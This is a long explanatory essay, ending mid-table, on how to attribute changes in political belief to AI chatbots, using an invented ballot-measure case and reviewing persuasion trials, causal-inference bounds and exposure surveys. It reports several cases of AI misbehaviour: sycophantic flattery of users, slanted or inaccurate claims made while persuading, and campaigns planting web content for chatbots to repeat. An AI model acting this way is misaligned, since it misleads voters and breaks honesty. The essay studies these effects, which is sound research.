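# Attributing changes in public belief to AI systems, and what interpretability can add

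## What it means to attribute a change in belief to an AI system

To attribute a change in belief to an AI system is to claim that people hold a view they would not have held without the system. People who make this claim usually also hold something specific about the system responsible, such as an instruction, a web page it drew on or the way its developer trained it. Attribution has become a practical question because people now ask chatbots about politics. Chatbots are conversational programs that run on a large language model (software that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it). It is unclear how many people use them this way. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the CITP Blog by researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys that put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information between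 8% and 40%, depending on how the survey asks.

Social scientists measure whether messages change people's beliefs, mostly through randomised experiments. These experiments can show that a model's answer changes readers' beliefs without showing why the answer favoured one side. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. Their work can explain why an answer favoured one side, even if hardly anyone read it.

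### The ballot-measure case

In an invented case, a state will vote on Measure 12, which would raise the fuel tax to pay for bus routes. Support is 49% in a poll when the campaign opens and 51% in a second poll just before the vote. Many voters in the state use a chatbot called Tern. The campaign against the measure claims that Tern raised support by two points because its developer trained it in a way that made it favour public spending.

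That sentence contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that public opinion changed, that Tern's answers changed it, and that training made those answers favor one side.

The two-point rise between the polls could easily be noise. If each poll asked 1,000 people, chance variation in who answered the phone gives the difference between them a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The pollsters would need roughly 5,000 respondents each time to bring the margin down to two. A belief shift here means the difference between what people think and what they would have thought had the suspected cause been absent and all else equal, so even a real rise between polls doesn't measure it. Support might have risen anyway after a popular governor's endorsement. Or it might have fallen four points under heavy advertising if Tern's answers hadn't held it up, in which case Tern's effect is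 much larger than the two-point rise.

The accusation also requires that Tern's answers reached enough people. Suppose a chatbot could have changed the minds only of voters who asked one about the election. If they make up 8% of the electorate, a two-point rise across the state requires a net 25 in every 100 of them to switch sides, which is hard to believe. If they make up 40%, it requires 5 in 100. This estimate is crude, since people repeat what they read to friends and Tern is only one of several chatbots, but it shows how much the accusation depends on the share of voters who asked a chatbot about the election, which surveys have not measured precisely.

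It can be hard to establish whether an answer is slanted. An answer is slanted if its wording, emphasis or selection favours one side of a political question, even if it contains no false statement. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) gives an example. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, summed up a campaign-finance measure on the California ballot as giving candidates more funding choices. The journalist, who had covered the topic for years, would argue that the measure is really about the influence of big money in politics. The summary may have been slanted, or it may have followed an official description. Readers cannot tell which from the text of the answer, or where the emphasis came from.

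### How a chatbot produces an answer

Finding where an emphasis came from requires knowing roughly how a model is trained. A developer starts with training data, a vast collection of text, and uses it to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. In further training, people or other models rate answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the kinds of answer that score well. The weights then stay fixed, and are the same for every user, until the developer releases a new version.

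When a voter types a question, the model converts it to numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every text. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick is usually partly random, the same question rarely gets the same answer twice.

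The chatbot also receives text besides the voter's question. The company operating it places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation. Retrieval adds passages from web pages the chatbot has just searched for, and chat memory adds material from the voter's earlier conversations. All of this text affects the activations, and therefore the answer, but does not change the weights.

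Interpretability researchers search a model's weights and activations for quantities that represent something recognisable, such as the topic of taxation or a guess that the user is conservative. They then alter those quantities and see whether the answer changes. If this works, it can show which internal quantities a slant in the answer depended on.

For the accusation against Tern to be true as stated, every link in the following chain has to hold:

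1. From data and instructions to internal state: the developer's training left Tern with weights that produce activations favourable to the measure when a voter asks about it.
2. From internal state to answer: those activations make the answer lean, so that without them the lean would disappear.
3. From answer to exposure: voters in the state received the leaning answers, from that version of Tern, before the second poll.
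4. From exposure to a person's belief: some of those voters came to support the measure and otherwise would not have.
5. From persons to public opinion: these voters, minus any whom the answers put off, add up to two points.

Disproving one link in the causal chain does not always clear Tern. If voters read slanted answers and changed their minds, but the slant came from something other than training, then Tern still changed opinion in the state, even though the accusation against its developer's training is false.

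### What "the AI did it" can refer to

The source of a shift in belief is whatever the shift is attributed to. "The AI" can mean at least six different sources, and each requires a different counterfactual because a different thing must be imagined absent.

| Source | How it might have tilted answers on Measure 12 | What to imagine absent |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Tern offers a verdict where rival chatbots decline | Tern, or the feature |
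| An operator's instruction | A line in the system prompt asks for a positive tone about public transport | That line |
| A retrieved page | The Yes campaign's page comes up first in Tern's searches | That page |
| Training data | Most of the text about fuel taxes came from people who like them | Those documents |
| A training choice | Raters gave higher scores to upbeat answers about public services | That round of training |
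| The user's own input | The voter once mentioned that she takes the bus to work | The remark, or Tern's memory of it |

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, but xAI did not clarify whether the same change was behind this, so the public had no explanation of where those statements came from.

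When a chatbot's answer draws on retrieved pages, someone outside the company may be responsible for the change in belief. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to pick up and repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a nonprofit, told NPR that an answer about a candidate may just reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". If the Yes campaign did this to Tern, Tern may have moved voters even though its training did not.

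Several sources can also combine to produce an effect. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter its users. OpenAI, its developer, said in an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have contributed in combination. They included a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. When changes combine like this, there may be no single one responsible for the effect.

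People who blame an AI system for a change in belief can easily overlook the user's own contribution. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026), an Arabic newspaper's account of a Yale study, describes about 2,500 people who discussed the US midterm elections with four chatbots. When users asked for a recommendation without giving their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of those conversations. Once users had stated their views, ChatGPT named one in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Whether a chatbot recommended a candidate therefore depended on both what the user had said and which chatbot they used.

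Memory can shift an AI system's answers even if the user states nothing on the day. In a study reported on the CITP Blog, Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings of slant spread). The shift is small, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary. If Tern pulled each side towards what it already favours on Measure 12, the effects would tend to cancel out in a statewide poll, unless one side used Tern much more than the other. A net rise of two points, if there was one, fits better with something all users share, such as the weights,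 the system prompt or a page that ranks high for everyone.

The same team's follow-up shows how easily a change in an AI system's answers can be attributed to the wrong cause. The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election, and CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers to requests for voting advice, up from 2 of 576 in the earlier audit. Before the vote, 78% of such questions had drawn citations to Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards none did. Losing that source may have made ChatGPT less restrained, but the election was also over, and the researchers had put their questions into the past tense ("who should I have voted for?"). They write that they cannot show which change was responsible. They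 could nearly rule out ChatGPT's memory as the cause, because 17 of the recommendations came with memory on and 17 with it off.

They could do so because they had a switch that turned memory off. Outsiders, at least, have no such switch for training data. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources, so it is hard to know what biases might shape the answers.

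### What a cause does, and what caused this

Even after investigators settle on one source, they still have two different questions to ask about it. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, which statisticians call a question about the effects of causes, and then that it had caused theirs, which is a question about the causes of effects. The court held that the plaintiffs had not established the general claim for the three lower doses, but that the claim could be considered for the highest. In the two test cases, it held that the plaintiffs could not establish the individual claim.

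For Tern, the question about effects of causes is whether reading its answers raises support for Measure 12 on average. Researchers can answer this by randomly assigning some voters to consult Tern and others not to, then comparing support in the two groups. The difference estimates the average treatment effect. If Y(1) is 1 when a voter would support the measure after reading Tern's answer, and Y(0) is 1 when the same voter would support it without reading it, the average effect is Pr(Y(1) = 1) − Pr(Y(0) = 1). Researchers estimate each term from a different group, so they don't need to observe any voter under both conditions.

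The question about causes of effects starts instead from the outcome. Maria read Tern's answer in October and now supports the measure. Under the "but for" test that courts often apply, the answer caused her support if she would have opposed the measure without reading it. As Dawid and Musio point out, both events are already known. The uncertainty is about how they are related, which depends on what she would have thought in a world where she never read the answer.

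Even a good experiment would not settle whether Maria owes her view to Tern. Suppose 50 in 100 voters support the measure without Tern and 52 in 100 support it with Tern. Tern may have won over two people and changed no one else's mind, or it may have won over 20 and put off 18. The experiment gives the same result either way, but 2 of the 52 supporters owe their view to Tern in the first case and 20 do in the second. Maria's case depends on that share, called the probability of necessity. No data can reveal it directly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without Tern's answer. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues more generally that even with the best possible data on the effects of causes, and some strong assumptions, uncertainty about the individual case remains.

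The result of a vote is also a single event, but it can be easier to attribute than Maria's change in belief. In *Understanding the Past*, Yamamoto uses the 2000 US presidential election as an example of an attribution question and quotes a study of the "butterfly ballot", a ballot layout in one Florida county that led some voters to choose the wrong candidate. The study concluded that Al Gore would have won a majority of Florida's certified votes with a different layout. Reaching that conclusion required knowing whether his net loss exceeded the margin, but not which voters had made the mistake. Similarly, if Measure 12 passes by half a point and Tern's net effect on the margin was reliably larger than that, Tern changed the result. The same effect would not have changed the result if the measure passed by 15 points.

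An investigator also has to choose the alternative world. Dawid and Musio ask whether a patient on 80 mg of Lipitor should be compared with the same patient on no drug or on 40 mg. For Tern, the alternative could be a state without Tern, where voters search the web or ask a cousin, or it could be the same Tern after different training. The accusation requires this second comparison. Even a well-run trial that compares Tern's users with people who read nothing answers a different question. Dawid and Musio hold that deciding what stays fixed between the real and imagined worlds is "a matter of imagination rather than science". That seems right, so an accuser should have to name the comparison before anyone starts measuring.

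### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Attributing a change in belief to an AI system does not settle whether anyone did something wrong. Influence is a broader term than persuasion or manipulation and covers any effect on what people think, including unintended effects. A chatbot that unintentionally misstates the cost of the bus routes influences its readers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

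Measuring a shift in belief does not distinguish between these. If Tern told voters accurately what the tax would cost them and which towns would get a bus, and two in a hundred changed their minds, then Tern caused the shift but, on these definitions, manipulated no one. An attempt at manipulation can also fail, and Akbulut and colleagues still count it as a harm because it disregards the person's ability to decide. They read European law as depending more on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. Whether a technique is likely to cause harm is a question about the effects of causes, which an experiment can help answer. Whether it caused harm that has already happened is the kind of question we asked about Maria.

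## Testing whether an AI's answers change minds, and what a trial says about one person

Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 voters before the ballot on Measure 12 and randomly assign 2,000 of them to ask Tern about it. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same share of bus riders and of people who made up their minds months ago, and roughly the same mix of traits nobody asked about. Both groups also live through the same campaign. If more of the Tern group support the measure afterwards, either Tern's answers caused the difference or chance put more supporters in that group. Comparing people who already use Tern with people who don't would leave other explanations open, because the users may be younger, more interested in politics or more in favour of buses, and any of these could explain why more of them support the measure.

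Statisticians can calculate how large a difference random assignment alone would produce. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about three points, so this trial could easily miss a true effect of two points. Researchers are more likely to detect such an effect if they ask people for their views both before and after the conversation, because much of the variation in final opinions existed beforehand.

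They also have to account for people who leave partway through. If Tern's answers annoy some opponents of the measure so much that they quit, the remaining Tern group will look more favourable to the measure even if nobody has changed their mind. In a very large set of UK trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment and found some evidence that the losses differed between groups. They reran the analysis as though everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

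### The choice of comparison

An average treatment effect depends on what the comparison group does. If the researchers testing Tern left the other 2,000 voters alone, the effect would include any change that comes from spending ten minutes thinking about a fuel tax. Having those voters chat with Tern about gardening would remove the effect of chatting itself. Giving them the official voter guide would show what Tern adds for someone who would have looked the measure up anyway. Testing the accusation requires giving them a version of Tern that went through different training.

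Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made several comparisons in one trial. In August 2025, some US participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Others watched a short video of a human advocate making the same case, and the rest watched a video unrelated to politics. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the advocate raised it by 13.5, so the chatbots' effect was about 7 points when compared with the advocate's video. The chatbots differed less from one another. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest, raised support by 22.4 points and Grok 4, the weakest, by 18.8.

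Even the 7 points don't measure only the effect of replacing a human with a machine, because the chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, while the video lasted at most a minute. The comparison is less reliable on the trial's other issue, the minimum wage, because a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page instead of the human video. Chen and colleagues moved those participants into the placebo group and took a figure for human persuasion from an earlier trial, so the people being compared had not been randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human. Reweighting the earlier trial's data to resemble the new sample lowered the human figure from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

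One comparison in the UK trials is close to what Tern's accusers need. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they treat as equal in size and different only in their later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, so a training choice can change how far a chatbot moves people. But here it changed how well the model argued a side the researchers had assigned, whereas Tern's developer is accused of making the model favour a side when users hadn't asked it to.

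### Trials of chatbots told to persuade

In most of the large trials, the researchers choose a side and tell the chatbot to win people over to it. In the best-known of them, published in *Nature* in December 2025, the chatbot promoted a candidate for national office. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 US citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to promote one of them. The researchers had told the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based.

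Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the second figure at more than two. In similar trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans moved more in a smaller US trial on legalising psychedelics, which Smithsonian magazine also reports, with shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. The shifts in the presidential trial may have been smaller because a chatbot could add little about two extremely familiar candidates.

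A shift of 3.9 points on such a scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, says in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* that about one in 25 respondents switched their stated vote in the United States, and about one in 10 did in Canada and Poland.

The UK trials, which *Science* published on the same day, covered 707 political issues, 19 models and 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The newer version of GPT-4o shifted agreement by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted agreement 41% more than a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o, so a trial in which people only read an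 answer may understate the effect of a long exchange.

Much of the persuasion seems to come from facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to supply facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, against 8.3 when they told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. The models' claims were often wrong. The newer GPT-4o's were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information and 78% under other instructions. But explicitly telling models to make things up did not make them more persuasive, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of producing so many claims. When Chen and colleagues used the same wording to ask for facts and evidence, it slightly helped three of their four models but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

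A campaign could also hire human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of them. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best experts could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. All the conversations took place by text, and the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

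| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

When the researchers limited the AI to the coached debaters' message length and writing speed, its advantage over them disappeared. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

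In an election, what people do matters as much as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked UK adults after a conversation whether they would sign a real petition, and counted only those who completed the form on the petition website with a name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in a second. The models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 conditions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the two effects also appeared in different people.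 Attitudes moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. Tern might therefore help Measure 12 pass by getting existing supporters to vote, without changing anyone's beliefs.

### How long the effect lasts

If a voter asked Tern about the measure in August, the answer's effect could fade before the November vote. In the UK trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Rand told The Straits Times that "around half" remained in Britain and one third in the US. At the US rate, a 3.9-point effect would shrink to 1.3 points.

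After that the effect keeps shrinking. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months after trials that compared AI with expert human persuaders. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In a separate trial, AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

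The small effect that remained after ten months is still useful evidence, because people who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have little reason to repeat it that much later. But these trials tested only one conversation or a handful. Someone who asks Tern about politics every week might accumulate small shifts, or might get used to its arguments and stop responding to them.

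### Trials of ordinary answers

Few voters who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure get one that has been instructed to campaign. Participants in the *Nature* trials were also paid volunteers, and according to Nature Asia they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Ethan Porter of George Washington University, who was not involved in the trials, says in Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, that it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment. The accusation against Tern concerns ordinary answers to people's questions, which far fewer trials have tested.

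*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-written accounts of history affect readers' opinions. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the researchers gave 1,912 people accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests by the Third World Liberation Front. The accounts were either GPT-4o's default summaries or the Wikipedia entries. Nobody had told GPT-4o to persuade, yet its readers expressed more liberal opinions about the events than Wikipedia's readers did. Karell described the difference as slight, from leaning towards a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one.

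Because the trial compared GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia's entries, it can't show which of the two leans, or whether both do. The result would be the same if GPT-4o's summaries lean left, if Wikipedia's entries lean right, or if both lean the same way to different degrees. Yale University attributes the lean to biases that GPT-4o picked up in training. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because the researchers varied the text that people read and not the training.

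The Yale trial also doesn't show that public opinion moved, because the researchers measured shifts in people they had asked to read the summaries. How far the US public has shifted depends on how many people read such summaries on their own, and on what they would have read instead. OECD's *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* nonetheless classifies the findings as a harm that is already occurring, because researchers measured shifts in opinion. It is a machine-written entry in an incident monitor and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

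Ordinary AI advice can also move people in a direction that few experts expect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. AI advice nevertheless brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would drive them further apart.

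This depolarising effect was smaller with the more sycophantic chatbot, for which the 29-point gap grew to 59, and the researchers could not distinguish the result from having no chat. A reporter comparing the two chatbots could truthfully write that sycophancy pushes people apart, while one comparing the ordinary chatbot with no chat could truthfully write that a sycophantic AI brings people together. The most likely explanation for both results is that even a flattering chatbot tells people things they had not considered. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate.

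Most of these tasks are very different from voting. On political attitudes, Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised issues, where standard models had no effect but deliberately sycophantic or anti-sycophantic ones sometimes did. So the evidence that everyday chatbot answers change political views is much weaker than the evidence that a chatbot can change them under instruction.

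If Tern draws both supporters and opponents of Measure 12 towards the middle, average support might stay the same even though many voters change their minds.

### From the average to Maria

Suppose a trial finds that 60% of voters who read Tern's answers support the measure, compared with 50% of voters who don't read them. This is a larger effect than anyone has claimed for Tern, and the trial has enough participants to rule out chance as the explanation. The trial still doesn't determine the probability of necessity, which here is the probability that Maria would not have supported the measure if she hadn't read Tern's answer.

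Every voter belongs to one of four types, according to whether she would support the measure with the answer and whether she would support it without. The trial fixes two sums. In every 100 voters, those who would support the measure either way and those the answer wins over add up to 60. Those who would support it either way and those the answer puts off add up to 50. Many combinations of the four types fit both sums, and the table gives the two extremes.

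| Type of voter, per 100 | Fewest won over | Most won over |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the measure either way | 50 | 10 |
| Won over: supports it only after reading | 10 | 50 |
| Put off: supports it only without reading | 0 | 40 |
| Opposes it either way | 40 | 0 |

Maria is one of the 60 who support the measure after reading. In the first column, 10 of those 60 owe their support to Tern, which is 17%. In the second it is 50 of the 60, or 83%. The number won over can't fall below 10, since that would require a negative number of people put off. It can't exceed 50 either, because only 50 voters would have opposed the measure without Tern and so were available to win over. If p₁ is the share who hold the belief with exposure and p₀ the share who hold it without, the general rule is

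max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁).

The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published these bounds in 2000 and proved that such a trial cannot give tighter ones, however many people take part. For the smaller effect discussed earlier, 52% against 50%, the bounds run from 4% to 96%, so Maria can learn almost nothing from them.

The bounds depend on four assumptions. Chance alone must decide who reads the answers. The answer Maria read must be of the kind tested in the trial and come from the same version of Tern. One voter's reading must not affect another's opinion, an assumption that fails if participants talk to each other. Finally, we must know nothing else about Maria that sets her apart from the voters in the trial, so that she could be any one of the 60.

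One more assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, turns the range into a single number. If Tern's answers never turn anyone against the measure, the first column is the only possibility and the probability of necessity is exactly 10/60, or about 17%. This is the lowest figure in the range, because ten conversions are enough to explain a ten-point gap if nobody moved the other way. The assumption therefore favors Tern over its accusers, even though it treats the answers as uniformly persuasive.

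Monotonicity is hard to verify, because an answer can persuade most people in every group that researchers think to examine and still push some people in those groups the other way. It looks doubtful for ordinary answers even before testing, because advice that draws people on both sides towards the middle, as Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot did, probably moves some towards a measure and others away from it.

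Civil courts often ask whether a cause was more likely than not to have been necessary. A randomized trial can establish that without assuming monotonicity only if the belief is more than twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, because only then does the lower bound exceed 50%. If half of voters would support Measure 12 anyway, no trial can meet that threshold, since even an answer that persuaded every reader would account for only half of its readers' support. But if 1% of people would hold a belief without reading a chatbot's answer and 3% hold it after reading one, at least two thirds of the believers in the second group believe it because of the answer. It is therefore easier to attribute rare beliefs to a chatbot than the ordinary political opinions that decide elections.

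Knowing more about people like Maria can narrow the range. For example, Maria chose to ask Tern, while nobody in the trial had that choice. Suppose that outside the trial, 40 of every 100 voters asked Tern and 28 of them support the measure, while 27 of the 60 who never asked support it. If the trial's participants represent all voters, the trial shows that 50 in 100 would support the measure if nobody had asked. Those 50 include the 27 supporters who never asked, so the other 23 must be among the 40 askers. At least 5 of the 28 supporters who asked therefore support the measure because of Tern. At most 17 do, because only 17 askers would have opposed it without Tern. The range for Maria narrows to between 18% and 61%.

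Knowing someone's initial view also helps. In the trials against expert persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with at most 34% for any class of human persuader. If those groups were otherwise alike, then at least 29% of the people who changed sides after talking to the AI, and possibly all of them, would not have done so after talking to a persuader from the best human class.

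### When two causes would each have been enough

Suppose Maria also received a leaflet from the Yes campaign in the week when she asked Tern, and either one alone would have convinced her to support the measure. If one had been absent, she would still have supported it because of the other. Under the "but for" test, neither counts as a cause, although she would have voted No if both had been absent.

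A trial with four groups can detect this pattern. Suppose support is 50% among voters who get neither Tern nor the leaflet, and 60% among those who get only Tern, only the leaflet, or both. If neither ever puts anyone off, the same 10 voters in every 100 must be responding to each. Among the 60 supporters in every 100 voters who got both, the probability of necessity is zero for Tern and for the leaflet separately, but 17% for the two together. If support were 70% with both, Tern and the leaflet would each be necessary for 10 of the 70 supporters, and the pair together for 20. In the first case, researchers who tested Tern only in towns where everyone had the leaflet would find no effect and could wrongly conclude that its answers never persuade.

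The same problem exists within a single chatbot. If a line in the system prompt and a lean from training would each be enough to tilt Tern's answer, deleting the line leaves the answer unchanged, and so does retraining the model to remove the lean while the line stays in place. An investigator who removes one source at a time will wrongly conclude that neither tilted the answer.

In such cases, some legal scholars replace the "but for" test with the question of whether the suspected cause was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the result. Tern's answer and the leaflet both pass, since each would have convinced Maria without the other. This fits the common judgement that two people who each start a fire big enough to burn down a house are both to blame. The test doesn't divide responsibility between the causes, and the order of events still has to be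 established. If the leaflet had fully convinced Maria on Monday and she asked Tern on Tuesday, Tern would only have told her what she already believed.

### Asking people what changed their mind

Maria can report what she read and how convincing it seemed. Asking her would be simpler, but neither she nor anyone else can observe what she would have thought if she had not opened Tern in October. When she says that the answer changed her mind, she is estimating this after the answer has had its effect.

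Myers and Rosenbluth quote a Trump supporter who told a pro-Harris chatbot mid-conversation, "i might just vote her instead". The message shows what the person was willing to type to a polite chatbot, but not what they would have thought a day later or without the chat. Myers and Rosenbluth also write that about one in 10 Canadian and Polish voters told the researchers that the conversations had persuaded them to switch. Rand described the result differently to AFP, in a report that The Straits Times carried. He said the researchers asked people how they would vote, and about one in 10 switched. In this account, nobody had to explain why. Some people change their answer whenever a pollster asks twice, so even that figure needs a comparison group before anyone credits it to the chatbot.

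When researchers have checked self-reports against measured effects, the match has depended on the outcome measured. In the petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they had learned from the conversation. Conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first study. For signing the petition the correlation was −0.15, so reports of learning a lot were not a good sign that the conversation had made people act. Even the strong correlation is between averages for whole groups, so an investigator can't use it to determine whether Maria is right about herself.

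People are also bad at identifying how a persuader influenced them. After the fundraising trial, donors and non-donors rated their conversation partner on 14 questions about techniques, such as whether it had stirred their emotions or asked for a small commitment first. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14, although it had been instructed to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. In their other trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

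Maria's testimony is more reliable on facts she could observe. If she told a pollster in September that she opposed the measure, before her October conversation with Tern, then she had not supported it all along. A saved copy of the conversation would show which answer she received and when, and whether it contained the argument she now repeats to her friends.

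## Finding out what people were actually told

A saved conversation would show what Tern told Maria. To test the accusation, investigators need a record of exposure across the whole state, meaning which voters received which answers, from which version of Tern, and when. Anyone can look up what a newspaper printed in October, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person, so outsiders rarely have such a record.

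NPR reports that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson told the chatbot that when he had brought up politics once before, it had replied only that it couldn't help. This time it helped him compare the Senate candidates issue by issue. Without a record of the earlier conversation, nobody can tell whether OpenAI changed ChatGPT in between or Johnson asked a different kind of question the first time.

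Users' standing instructions, like chance and memory, can lead a chatbot to give two people different answers on the same day. David Rand, a Cornell researcher who worked on some of the persuasion trials, told Marketplace that he instructs his chatbot to tell him what it thinks is true, not what he wants to hear, and that this changes how it responds.

Experimenters don't fully control exposure either. They can randomly assign people to a chatbot, but each person's messages then shape its replies. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same uncivil chatbot. The two will probably have very different conversations. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is still sound. But if researchers compare people within the chatbot group according to what it told them, they can't separate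 the effect of the words from the effect of being someone who prompts such words. For example, voters who got a glowing answer about Measure 12 may have phrased their question favorably.

Many people also read AI text outside chatbots, in search summaries, posts and messages from friends. If nobody labels the text as AI-written, readers can't report having seen it.

### Asking people whether they used a chatbot

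Surveys are the usual way to estimate how many people consulted a chatbot, but the best-known ones measure different things. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) covers use for that year's elections, while its *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) covers use for news in general. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a poll, conducted with the firm Change Research, about what voters planned to do. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers use for politics at any time. The often-quoted 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, two US nonprofits, and appears in Princeton CITP (2026).

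| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
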